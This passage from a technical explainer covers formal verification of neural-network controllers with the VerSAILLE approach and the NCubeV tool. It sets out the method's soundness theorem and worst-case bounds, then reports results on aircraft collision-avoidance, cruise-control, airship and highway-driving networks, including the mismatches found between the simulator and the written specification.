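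Finer bounds alone do not reliably remove the need for this check. For the original network, adding the tangents at $z = 1$ and $z = 3$ shrinks the range of inputs that look unsafe from between 1 and 3 to between 1.5 and 2.5, and more tangents shrink it further. But unless a tangent touches the curve exactly at $z = 2$, the bound there is below 1 while the network outputs 1, so some neighbourhood of 2 looks unsafe however many pieces the bound has. A tangent at exactly 2 would solve this, but placing it there requires knowing where the network comes closest to the limit.

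The cruise control's margin also disappears along the edge of its invariant, so this isn't unique to the example. In the aircraft experiments, the exact check was necessary to prove one of the networks safe.

### What the theorem promises

Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete. Let $g$ be a piecewise linear network, $p$ a formula of real arithmetic, and $R$ a set of bounded ranges for all inputs and outputs. Then Mosaic returns "unsafe" if and only if there is an input $z$ such that $(z, g(z))$ lies within $R$ and satisfies $p$.

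If a real counterexample exists, the algorithm finds one. The counterexample satisfies $p_o$, because the added implications don't change the solutions, so it belongs to some tile and satisfies that tile's linear query. Stage 3 must include it in one of the regions, and stage 4 then finds a solution in that region. Stage 4 never reports a spurious counterexample, because it only accepts inputs that satisfy all the original conditions with the network's true output. The algorithm also terminates, because there are finitely many tiles and regions and real arithmetic is decidable.

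Both restrictions in the theorem are necessary for this construction. Without bounded ranges, stage 1 can fail because $z^2$ eventually outgrows any straight line, so no function with finitely many straight pieces stays above it on the whole number line. The outputs also need ranges because they appear in the monitor's polynomials. As the cruise-control specification showed, a command outside its range goes unreported, so the ranges should be chosen with some care.

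The network has to be piecewise linear because stages 3 and 4 depend on regions where it is a single linear function. LeakyReLU and HardTanh networks have such regions, but a sigmoid network doesn't because it curves everywhere. NCubeV handles only ReLU. Extending it looks feasible, since the 2023 work on star sets extends the necessary operations to a larger family of piecewise linear activation functions.

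The theorem assumes exact arithmetic at every stage of the algorithm, but the programs that carry it out may use floating-point numbers, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that Z3 always finishes. If a user limits Z3's time per region, some regions may remain undecided.

### The worst case

The bound on NCubeV's running time for $M$ atoms, $N$ ReLU neurons and $I$ inputs is a product of three factors:

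$$2^M \cdot 2^N \cdot 2^{2^I} \;=\; 2^{M + N + 2^I}.$$

The first factor is the number of ways to make $M$ atoms true or false, which limits how many combinations stage 2 can produce. Because the search also covers the linear conditions from stage 1, $M$ should include them. The second is the number of on/off patterns and limits how many regions nnenum can return for one query. The third is the cost of the exact check for one region. It is doubly exponential because of cylindrical algebraic decomposition, but only in the number of inputs, since no other variables remain. (For simplicity, Teuber and colleagues treat other quantities, such as the degree of the polynomials, as fixed.)

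If the formula contains the whole network instead, the patterns no longer appear as a separate factor, but the neurons count as variables and $N$ moves into the double exponent:

$$2^M \cdot 2^{2^{N+I}} \;=\; 2^{M + 2^{N+I}}.$$

Adding a neuron doubles Mosaic's bound, but in the direct encoding it doubles the term $2^{N+I}$ in the exponent, which squares the corresponding factor of the running time.

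Mosaic's bound also grows sharply with the number of inputs $I$, because each additional input doubles $2^I$. This value is 4 for two inputs, 1,024 for ten, and over a million for twenty. The bound is therefore encouraging for controllers that read a few distances and speeds, but not for networks that process camera images.

In practice, the numbers of regions are far below these limits. For a cruise-control network with 256 neurons, the limit is about $10^{77}$ regions per query, but NCubeV discarded between 1,306 and 5,658 spurious regions in total, depending on the bounds it used. Most neurons stay either on or off throughout a tile, so they don't cause a split.

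### Do finer bounds save time?

OVERT has a setting, $N$, that controls how fine its bounds are. Teuber and colleagues ran NCubeV with $N$ set to 1, 2 and 3, and also without passing any approximate conditions to the verifier. They tested the two four-layer cruise-control networks from the solver comparison and a smaller one with two layers of 64 neurons.

| Bounds | Two layers | Four layers | Four layers, retrained | Spurious regions (four layers, original) |
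|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| setting 1 | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| setting 2 | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| setting 3 | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

By the completeness theorem, the setting can't affect whether a network passes, only how long the check takes. Compared with using no bounds, even the coarsest bounds cut the time by more than half for the two larger networks and by a little over a quarter for the small one. Teuber and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of regions. The linear bounds rule out many regions before the exact check, but this helps less with a small network, which has fewer regions and for which the time spent constructing the bounds matters more.

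The results are mixed beyond setting 1. Setting 2 is the fastest for the retrained network but the slowest for the original one, where it is slower than using no bounds. Setting 3 is the slowest for the small network.

Teuber and colleagues suspect two causes. The first is that finer bounds have more pieces, which lead to more tiles and more queries, each with its own overhead. The second is their treatment of maxima, which replaces a bent bound with a flat one across the entire range and may give a worse result than a lower setting would have given. In the earlier calculation with $u^2$, two chords merged back into one, so the extra piece simply brought no benefit. With more complicated expressions, the loss could be larger.

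The last column of the table is consistent with both suspected causes. Setting 2 has nearly three times as many spurious regions as setting 1, as expected if its bounds are looser. Double counting might explain some of the increase, since a region that spans several tiles can be counted once in each. But if that were the main cause, setting 3 should have even more spurious regions, and it has the fewest. Setting 3 still takes 139 seconds, compared with 87 for setting 1, which suggests that the additional queries add overhead.

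These are single runs on three networks, so small differences such as 47 against 53 seconds mean little. Teuber and colleagues left a closer analysis to future work and focused on setting 1 for the rest of their experiments. It is hard to predict which setting will be fastest for a new network. However, every setting must give the same answer, so a user with spare processors could start several at once and take the first result.

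## What did the method find in aircraft collision-avoidance networks?

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues checked come from VerticalCAS, an open-source research system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes VerticalCAS as a highly simplified policy loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft. The results therefore concern a research model, not the system that airliners will carry.

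The aircraft with the system on board is the ownship, and the other one is the intruder. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and, at the same moment, within 100 feet vertically. (The 2024 paper has "or" between the two distances, but the safety condition it uses requires both.)

VerticalCAS chooses among nine advisories, normally once per second:

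| Advisory | Meaning | Vertical speed required (ft/min) | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | clear of conflict | any | none |
| DNC / DND | do not climb / do not descend | at most 0 / at least 0 | g/4 |
| DES1500 / CL1500 | descend / climb | at least 1,500 down / up | g/4 |
| SDES1500 / SCL1500 | strengthen descent / climb | at least 1,500 down / up | g/3 |
| SDES2500 / SCL2500 | strengthen descent / climb | at least 2,500 down / up | g/3 |

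The system uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU neurons, or 270 in total. Its inputs are the intruder's relative altitude $h$, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time $\tau$ until the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. The network scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

The previous advisory also limits which advisories the system may issue next. After DNC or DND, it may issue only the first five in the table. After DES1500 or CL1500, it may also strengthen to 1,500 ft/min. After any strengthened advisory, it may issue any of the nine.

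### The envelope for aircraft

Teuber and colleagues did not have to invent an envelope for this case. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, had already proved one in KeYmaera X. They describe an advisory by a direction $w$, which is $+1$ for up and $-1$ for down, and a target vertical speed $v_{lo}$. If $r$ is the horizontal distance, $r_v$ the closing speed and $v$ the ownship's vertical speed, the motion is

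$$r' = -r_v,\quad h' = -v,\quad v' = a \;\;\&\;\; (wv \ge wv_{lo} \,\lor\, wa \ge a_{lo}).$$

The condition on the right means the pilot either has reached the target speed or is accelerating towards it at the required minimum $a_{lo}$.

At each decision, the envelope lets the system keep its current advisory or switch to a new one that passes a test. The test follows the weakest response that still obeys the new advisory, because every other obedient response takes the ownship further in the advised direction. Let $(r_n, h_n)$ be the ownship's position on that path at time $t$. The advisory passes if, at every future time,

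$$|r - r_n| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad w(h - h_n) < -100.$$

Whenever the aircraft are horizontally close, the intruder must be more than 100 feet below a climbing ownship, or more than 100 feet above a descending one. This condition has no time limit, so an advisory passes only if the pilot could follow it forever without an NMAC. The invariant is the same condition applied to the current advisory. Jeannin and colleagues also proved an equivalent version without "at every future time", which is a plain arithmetic formula with several cases.

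Suppose both aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude and 6 seconds remain. Under CL1500, the ownship takes about 3.1 seconds to reach 25 feet per second and climbs 111 feet in the 6 seconds, so the advisory passes with 11 feet to spare. If the intruder is 20 feet higher, the separation is only 91 feet and CL1500 fails. SCL1500 just passes, at 101 feet, because it requires a stronger acceleration. DES1500 passes easily, at 131 feet.

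The model relies on generous assumptions: the aircraft approach head-on at a constant closing speed, the intruder doesn't change its vertical speed, and the pilot reacts immediately. The ACAS X specification that Jeannin and colleagues worked from allows the pilot up to 5 seconds to react, or 3 seconds for strengthened advisories.

This envelope excludes COC, which has no target speed and leaves the pilot free to do anything. Jeannin and colleagues built a second model that permits COC if some advisory would still be safe after the wait for the next decision and the time the pilot takes to react. Teuber and colleagues used the first model and ignored COC answers, so they never count COC as a mistake in their query.

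### Two networks passed and six failed

The main analysis covers intruders in level flight, with altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, an ownship vertical speed of up to 100 feet per second, and $\tau$ between 6 and 40 seconds. The lower limit on $\tau$ is 6 seconds because VerticalCAS gives the network $\tau = 6$ whenever less time remains. Without this rule, the underlying policy tends to advise COC when an NMAC is imminent and unavoidable.

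| Previous advisory | Result | Run time | Counterexample regions | First counterexample | Linear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | safe | 0.35 h | none | none | 1,700 |
| DND | safe | 0.28 h | none | none | 1,800 |
| DES1500 | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h | 12,500 |
| CL1500 | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h | 13,100 |
| SDES1500 | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h | 18,600 |
| SCL1500 | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h | 21,800 |
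| SDES2500 | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h | 19,000 |
| SCL2500 | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h | 18,600 |

The long run times are for finding every unsafe region. Checking only whether a network fails would have taken 2 to 83 minutes.

The number of queries grows with the number of advisories that may follow, which probably explains part of the difference in run time. DNC and DND may have passed partly because the system can't issue any of the strengthened advisories after them. Every level-flight collision that Teuber and colleagues present involves a strengthened advisory.

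Only DNC's proof needed the exact arithmetic check, because the linear bounds alone left spurious counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the linear approximations in Julian and colleagues' earlier work would not have been enough to prove DNC safe.

An experiment in that earlier work seems to suggest the opposite. Julian and colleagues varied the length of their line segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds and placed them both inside and outside the true boundary. Each version produced 1,476 counterexamples. But they tested only the network for previous advisory COC, which has many violations whatever the approximation. Spurious counterexamples matter most for a network with no real ones, because a single spurious one is enough to block the proof.

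The two passes also depend on the intruder flying level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, a non-exhaustive search found counterexamples for DNC and DND too. In one, the network outputs CL1500 after DNC, and an NMAC follows. In these counterexamples, the advised speed is measured relative to the intruder. If the intruder is climbing at 1,000 ft/min, "climb at 1,500" then means 2,500 ft/min relative to the ground. A pilot would more naturally read it as 1,500 ft/min relative to the ground. The two readings agree when the intruder flies level, but otherwise a counterexample under one may not be a counterexample under the other.

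### A reversal that ends in a near collision

In the collision that Teuber and colleagues show in their main text, the network reverses direction from the previous advisory, CL1500, to SDES1500. The NMAC occurs 6 seconds later.

A late reversal is dangerous because it uses up the time that either manoeuvre needs. Suppose the ownship is climbing at 25 feet per second, the intruder is at the same altitude, and 6 seconds remain (these numbers were chosen here and are not from the printed case). If the pilot follows the first advisory and keeps climbing, the aircraft will be 150 feet apart vertically, which is enough. If the pilot reverses at g/3, the ownship continues upwards for 2.3 seconds, takes another 2.3 seconds to return to its starting altitude, and is only about 33 feet below it after 6 seconds.

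Of the six collisions printed for level flight, five are reversals. The sixth has SDES2500 both before and after the decision, which is puzzling because in the model by Jeannin and colleagues, the system may always keep an advisory while the invariant holds for it. Either the caption contains an error, or the query covered a wider set of states, such as all states where at least one advisory is safe.

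### What "safe" means for one network out of nine

The result for DNC covers a single network's decisions. In every covered state inside the invariant, that network outputs either COC or an advisory that prevents an NMAC for as long as the pilot follows it.

The previous advisory determines which network selects the next one. If the DNC network issues CL1500, the CL1500 network takes over one second later. The CL1500 advisory is safe if the pilot keeps following it, but the CL1500 network has 34,658 counterexample regions and may replace the climb with the reversal described above. Further analysis would be needed to determine whether an encounter can get from DNC into one of those regions.

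The VerSAILLE theorem requires the query to have no solution for the whole controller. The nine networks can be treated as a single controller that also takes the previous advisory as an input, with each row of the table as one case of its query. Six of these cases have counterexamples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the complete system. The table omits the ninth case, where the previous advisory is COC, even though that network produces the system's first alert.

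The induction does work within a small part of the system. As long as the system issues only DNC and DND, one of the two verified networks makes the next decision, and the induction can continue for any number of rounds. It stops when the system issues COC or switches to one of the other networks.

Leaving out COC weakens the result further, because a network that always output COC would pass this test without ever issuing a warning. The omission matters in practice because COC advisories made up 2,605 of the 3,957 counterexamples in the study by Julian and colleagues.

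An "unsafe" result also needs careful interpretation, because the envelope rejects an advisory that would cause an NMAC if the pilot followed it forever, even though the system can issue a better one a second later. ACAS X engineers raised this objection when Jeannin and colleagues showed them their first results. ACAS X deliberately starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary, to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily. The engineers therefore regarded many of the reported violations as false alarms. Some of the 113,874 regions in the table may be harmless for the same reason, though the printed collisions show that not all are.

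### Earlier analyses of the same kind of network

In response to the engineers, Jeannin and colleagues defined a weaker requirement. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. Julian and colleagues applied this idea to networks of the same size as those Teuber and colleagues checked. They assumed the pilot follows an advisory for one second, after which the system may issue its strongest reversal or strengthening. A counterexample is a state in which the network gives an unsafeable advisory even though a safeable one exists.

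They divided the unsafeable regions into slices with straight edges and ran 42,032 queries in Reluplex, an early network verifier. This took 11 hours on nine threads. Leaving out COC, they found 117 counterexamples in the network used after DNC and 200 in the one used after DND. Teuber and colleagues call both networks safe.

These results can both be right. They likely differ because the two groups searched different sets of states. Julian and colleagues searched wherever some advisory can still be corrected in time, while Teuber and colleagues searched only where an advisory is already safe without correction, so a counterexample in the first set may lie outside the second. Julian and colleagues also assumed the worst case for the closing speed, in which the aircraft may never separate horizontally again. The criterion for advisories can't explain the difference, because an unsafeable advisory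 is also unsafe under the stricter rule.

Many of their counterexamples lie where the regions for climbing and descending meet at a single point. To pass, the network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, which they consider unrealistic for any neural network. They suggested requiring safety only where at least two advisories are safeable.

A closed-loop study from the same year reached a much more favourable result. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved a complete VerticalCAS controller safe for all time, including its COC advisories. Their method has four steps:

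1. Divide the input space into 653,600 small cells.
2. Use a network verifier to find every advisory that each network could give somewhere in each cell.
3. Start from all cells with $\tau = 40$ and compute which cells the aircraft could be in one second later, assuming that any advisory possible in a cell could occur anywhere in it.
4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells contains an NMAC or stops changing.

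The set stopped changing 29 seconds after $\tau$ reached zero. Every further step gives the same set, so the result has no time limit.

They then tested how far the pilot could deviate from the acceleration assumed for each advisory, such as 12.2 ft/s² for CL1500. The largest deviation allowed is $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$, the vertical separation at $\tau = 0$ was at least 390 feet. With $\delta = 5$, the minimum fell to 101 feet, which was barely enough. With $\delta = 6$, the proof failed, possibly only because the cells overstate what the aircraft can do.

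Three differences help explain why Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop study proves the whole controller safe while Teuber and colleagues find six of the networks they checked unsafe. First, the networks in the closed-loop study are different and smaller, with five layers of 25 neurons and no input for the intruder's vertical speed. Second, its encounters begin 40 seconds out or with an intruder arriving from far above or below, which leaves out close situations that the controller would never let develop. Third, a later advisory may correct an earlier one. The pilot's minimum effort can't explain the different results, since at $\delta = 5$ Julian and Kochenderfer allow weaker responses than Jeannin and colleagues do.

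The studies agree that reversals are dangerous. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave the pilot a reaction time of three seconds, many near mid-air collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still carrying out an older advisory. Blocking a second reversal removed these cases. There is no such result with a delayed pilot for the networks that passed in the study by Teuber and colleagues.

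Genin and colleagues came closer to the VerSAILLE approach but worked on a different controller. According to Teuber and colleagues, Genin's group trained simplified networks that output a single acceleration, and acknowledges that its box approximation is incomplete. Genin's group didn't publish the networks, exact formulas or run times, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

Bak and Tran studied the horizontal ACAS Xu system, whose 45 networks choose among five turn advisories. They rounded the system's state to a grid and searched backwards from collisions. Teuber and colleagues object that this method analyses a substitute for the real controller. The objection does not apply if the aircraft's software rounds its measurements in the same way. Bak and Tran found collisions, but these don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for their own horizontal system, which fixes the speeds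 at 200 and 185 feet per second. That proof already failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

Other work has changed the goal or the network. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives probabilities for networks based on VerticalCAS instead of ruling out every NMAC. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) builds the safeable condition into the predictor, so it can't give an unsafeable advisory. In the two cases reported for VerticalCAS, the predictor had no violations and accuracies of 96.7% and 94.8%.

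Work on these networks continues in 2026. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes a way to certify the open-source vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems. Each of its nine vertical networks has 4,053,465 training points, one for every combination of 65 relative altitudes, 39 vertical speeds per aircraft and 41 times. The verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 checks, each limited to 116 seconds, that cover ten input-output properties. Both the proposal and the competition checks concern single decisions, not the closed loop.

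## What did it find in car and airship controllers?

The aircraft networks came from other researchers, and NCubeV's counterexamples showed where they fail but did not lead to better networks. For cars and an airship, the people who ran the verifier also trained the networks. They used reinforcement learning, which tests a network's commands in a simulator and adjusts the network to collect more reward. They could therefore compare how a network did in the simulator with the verifier's results, and use those results in further training.

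### Retraining a cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained the two-layer and four-layer cruise-control networks mentioned earlier, which had run times from 47 to 300 seconds. They report no verdict for the smaller network. The larger one failed because it gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs.

This is a share of the input space, not of driving time, so it doesn't give a crash rate. To test whether the unsafe commands could lead to crashes, Teuber and colleagues started simulations inside the counterexample regions, and some of the simulations ended in a crash. In one, the controller issued the command that led to the crash at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. This is the state worked through earlier, where the monitor requires braking of more than about 22.

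They then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs inside the counterexample regions so that it got much more practice where it had failed. Only about 3% of runs would have started there if the starting states had been spread evenly over the inputs. They chose 13% because it worked best among the several shares they tried. The share presumably can't be raised without limit, because the network also has to keep practising ordinary driving.

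After two rounds of this, NCubeV found the network safe everywhere except in one box, where the gap is at most 0.08 and the relative velocity is between −2 and 0.1. The box makes up less than a hundred-thousandth of the states inside the invariant.

The braking the monitor requires changes very quickly in that box, which may be why training didn't fix the problem. At a closing speed of 1, the network has to brake at more than 10 if the gap is 0.05, more than 50 if it is 0.01, and almost 100 if it is 0.005. The gap input ranges from 0 to 100, so the network's output would have to rise by 90 over less than a two-thousandth of that range.

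A backup controller that brakes fully inside the box fixes the problem. Full braking passes the monitor in every state of the invariant, so the network and backup together satisfy the envelope everywhere, and the safety theorem covers them. The backup would rarely have to act for long. For example, if the car enters the box with a closing speed of 2 and brakes fully for 0.1 seconds, the gap is at least 0.3 afterwards, and the network can take over again.

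### An airship that never crashed in tests

The second study concerns an airship that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. An earlier safety proof for this problem used a logic for games, with the airship and the wind as opponents. Teuber and colleagues translated it into a contract in differential dynamic logic and proved the new version. The contract allows any wind behavior within set limits.

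They trained a network for 1.4 million steps in a simulator with uniformly random turbulence. It never crashed in a 30,000-step test run. They expected the verifier to find it safe, or nearly so, but for obstacles with a circumference of 40, NCubeV found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space.

The check took 4.1 hours. Most of the work went into constructing the linear bounds and running the exact arithmetic test, where Teuber and colleagues gave Z3 only 4 seconds per region. Z3 confirmed a real violation in 72 regions, which is firm evidence against the network. Any region it can't settle in time has to stay on the list as potentially unsafe, so the list covers every violation but may include harmless regions. The phrase "large parts of the input space" may therefore overstate how much of it is unsafe.

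The tests missed all this because the dangerous commands lead to a crash only under particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the wind pushes the airship sideways at each step by a random amount between −1 and 1. Over 100 steps the pushes mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 6 in either direction. The worst wind within the same limits pushes by 1 at every step, for a total of 100. The chance that the random wind adds up to even 50 is below one in $10^{15}$.

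A controller that fails under a sustained push of 50 would therefore pass as many random tests as one could actually run. Testing in a different kind of wind would help expose the failure, but running the same test for longer wouldn't. The network was also trained in this random wind, so it had almost no opportunity to learn how to handle a sustained push. Real wind, unlike the simulated wind, often blows from one side for a long time.

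### A model of highway driving

In the cruise-control model, the car in front never brakes. Prebet and colleagues dropped that assumption for a case study set by the 2025 ABZ conference. The case study came with a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and some trained networks.

The model has two cars of length $L$ in a single lane. The ego car has position $x_e$ and speed $v_e$, and the other car has position $x_o$ and speed $v_o$. Neither car drives backwards or exceeds a top speed $V$. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment and any number of times. The ego car decides at irregular intervals of at most $T$ seconds.

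The ego car's braking force can also be anything from $B_{\min}$, the guaranteed minimum, to $B_{\max}$, the strongest braking possible, both written as positive numbers. The other car may brake with the full $B_{\max}$.

If the ego car is behind, the worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as possible. The invariant requires that the ego car would still stop in time:

$$x_e + L \le x_o \quad\text{and}\quad x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2B_{\min}} + L \;<\; x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B_{\max}}.$$

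The two fractions are the stopping distances. A new command $a$, positive for accelerating and negative for braking, has to leave enough room as well, and the envelope distinguishes three cases:

- If the ego car brakes at $B_{\min}$ or harder, the invariant is enough. Even if the brakes are currently stronger than $B_{\min}$, the car can't rely on that lasting.
- If it brakes more gently but will stop before its next decision, its stopping distance at the current braking replaces $v_e^2/(2B_{\min})$.
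- In all other cases, it must be able to carry out the command for $T$ seconds and brake afterwards. This adds $\left(1 + \frac{a}{B_{\min}}\right)\left(Tv_e + \tfrac12 aT^2\right)$ to its stopping distance.

To see how large these terms are, suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with $T = 1$ second and $B_{\max} = 5$ m/s². The table gives the free space that each command requires between the cars.

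| Command | $B_{\min} = 5$ | $B_{\min} = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| brake | more than 0 m | more than 40 m |
| hold speed | more than 20 m | more than 60 m |
| accelerate at 5 m/s² | more than 45 m | more than 107.5 m |

If both cars have equally good brakes, each needs 40 metres to stop, so an ego car that is already braking could follow directly behind the one in front. If the ego car can count on only half the braking force, it needs 80 metres and must start at least 40 metres behind.

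Unlike the cruise-control monitor, this one doesn't need an extra clause for the moment when the gap is smallest. In the worst case, the front car brakes at least as hard as the ego car, so the gap can't shrink and then grow again while both are moving.

Between two decisions, the proof's invariant replaces $T$ with the time left until the next decision. When the ego car is in front, Prebet and colleagues view the road from a point moving at the top speed $V$. From there, both cars appear to move backwards, and a car reaching top speed appears to stop, so the same argument works with braking and accelerating exchanged. KeYmaera X checks each of the two main safety proofs in about 15 seconds, not counting the lemmas they use.

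The networks choose only between braking, idling and accelerating. Braking is always allowed inside the invariant, so the query for a car following another reduces to whether the network ever idles or accelerates without enough space.

### The first highway network

Prebet and colleagues trained their first network with the simulator's default traffic. According to their slides, it has two layers of 256 neurons. The network never crashed in 1,000 simulations that started inside the invariant. NCubeV then ran for 3.6 hours on the two-car case and returned the 14,917 counterexample regions mentioned earlier.

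In a second round of simulations, the front car made an emergency stop and the ego car could brake only at $B_{\min}$. With the same network in control, the ego car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

They also tested two ways of using the monitor while the car drives. VeriPhy replaces a rejected command with the envelope's fallback, which is to brake. Justified Speculative Control picks the highest-scoring action that the monitor allows.

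| | Network alone | With VeriPhy | With Justified Speculative Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic: reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Default traffic: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Front car brakes: reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Front car brakes: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

A network that failed verification can still drive without crashing if a monitor screens its commands. In default traffic, VeriPhy reduces the reward by about 5%. Justified Speculative Control doesn't measurably reduce it, probably because it can choose a milder action than braking. Justified Speculative Control idled in 6.3% of time steps, while VeriPhy never did.

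The proof predicts zero crashes for both methods, but the simulations are still a useful check because Prebet and colleagues wrote their own Python version of VeriPhy, without the original's verified translation into machine code, and because the simulator doesn't move cars exactly as the model does.

### Where the simulator departs from the specification

The simulator used for training, highway-env, explains much of what the verifier found in the network. Prebet and colleagues found several differences between the simulator and the written specification.

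The first is the mismatch described earlier, in which "brake" can make a slow car speed up. "Faster" can also make the car brake if its target speed is below its current speed.

The replacement configuration, which sets the acceleration directly, is also easy to get wrong. It takes the lowest and highest acceleration. It also accepts a longer list, but uses only the first two entries and fills in the values between them. Somebody who enters −5, 0 and 5 for the three actions would presumably get −5, −2.5 and 0, so the car couldn't accelerate.

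The other differences explain why the first network did so badly behind a braking car:

- The simulator always gave the ego car its full braking force. According to the specification, the force can be as low as $B_{\min}$.
- The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion. Its cars rarely brake hard, so the network seldom experienced an emergency stop.
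- The simulator seems to start its runs from only a small part of the permitted states.

Prebet and colleagues inferred the last point by comparing two sets of runs. The network had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary runs with default traffic, but 538 when the runs began from states that NCubeV supplied. The front car followed the same driver model in both cases, so the starting states are the most likely explanation for the difference.

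### A second attempt

For the second network, Prebet and colleagues changed the training to address these points. They started 80% of the runs inside the invariant. In every control round, each of the other cars had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop, which it then continued. At that rate, a given car starts braking within ten rounds in about 80% of runs.

For the braking force, they instead left the simulator as it was and assumed $B_{\min} = B_{\max} = 5$. This makes the task easier, but the guarantee no longer covers weak brakes. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier.

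The new network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with a braking front car, and its reward of 16.08 was close to the first network's with a monitor. But it again failed verification, on a query that covered two to five cars. The query included the assumption that each car further ahead is faster than the car behind it, so that the car directly in front of the ego car can always avoid the next one.

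| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 × 256 | 2 × 16 |
| Cars in the query | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, front car brakes | 3,593 | 8,713 |

With one simulation per region in default traffic, 44% of the second network's runs ended in a crash, against 4% of the first's. These rates don't show whether the new training helped, because the two queries differed. The first query rejected any command that would be dangerous with weak brakes, but the default simulator always provided strong ones, so many violations did not cause a crash. The second query had no such safety margin and included more cars. The crashes still show that 1,000 clean simulations were poor evidence of safety for the second network too.

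Even full braking from the start couldn't prevent 181 of the crashes in default traffic and 40 of those with a braking front car. This is puzzling because, according to the proof, such crashes can't happen from a state inside the invariant.

The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats the speed as constant within each step. In the method's simplest form, a braking car covers the whole step at its old speed before it slows down, so it travels too far. For a car that brakes from speed $v$ to a standstill with steps of length $h$, the extra distance is $vh/2$.

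Suppose the ego car drives at 30 m/s, the front car at 10 m/s, and both brake to a stop. A simulation with 10 steps per second stops the ego car 1.5 metres too far ahead and the front car 0.5 metres too far ahead, so the gap between them is one metre too small. With 100 steps per second, the gap is only 0.1 metres too small. If the exact gap is half a metre, the cars collide in the coarse simulation but not in the fine one.

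Prebet and colleagues call such events Euler crashes. When they used finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe networks. The evidence is good but limited to two networks on a single lane. The conclusion also depends on treating the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong. They raise this issue and ask whether they should have built a different model instead of changing the network's actions. The written specification supported their choice, but many projects have none, and then a mismatch alone doesn't show which side needs to change.

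### What a complete list adds to testing

Random tests can miss a fault by chance or because they sample from the wrong distribution. A network that crashes in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a crash, and more runs would reduce that chance. When the distribution is wrong, as with the airship's wind and the highway simulator's traffic, more runs of the same kind hardly help, and you can't tell from the results that anything is missing. The verifier doesn't sample, so it can find both kinds of fault.

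A better search for crashes could also have found some of these faults, but it couldn't guarantee that the states it didn't report are safe. The cruise control's backup brake depends on that guarantee because it acts only in one small box of states, so the network must be safe everywhere else.

The lists are complete only within the query's ranges, however, and only if the model is right.

It is less certain how well counterexamples work as training material. Training on them nearly eliminated the unsafe commands of a cruise control with two inputs, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a harder problem. In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues changed the traffic and the choice of starting states for the second network, but they don't describe starting any runs inside the counterexample regions. That network's failure is therefore not evidence against training on counterexamples.

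### Related case studies from 2026

There seems to be no case study from 2026 that uses VerSAILLE or NCubeV, but several have similar aims. *Vancomycert* divides the proof in the same way for a network that doses an antibiotic every 12 hours. The proof assistant Rocq covers unlimited time, and the network verifier Marabou checks that the current drug concentration plus the peak caused by the next dose stays below a limit. In the model, this peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear, unlike those in the car studies, and an ordinary verifier can check it.

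*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) also combines proofs about a network with proofs about the system around it. Its example is a car that must never leave the road, where a network replaces the hand-written controller from an earlier proof.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies KeYmaera X to a vehicle controller from Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars. It builds on a published model, but the old proofs used commands that recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer support, so the proofs had to be redone from scratch. The same problem can arise when VerSAILLE is used with envelopes from the literature. A proved envelope remains valid, but anyone who wants to check or adapt its proof years later may have to rebuild the proof first.

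## Does the guarantee survive rounding errors, noise and faults in the tools?

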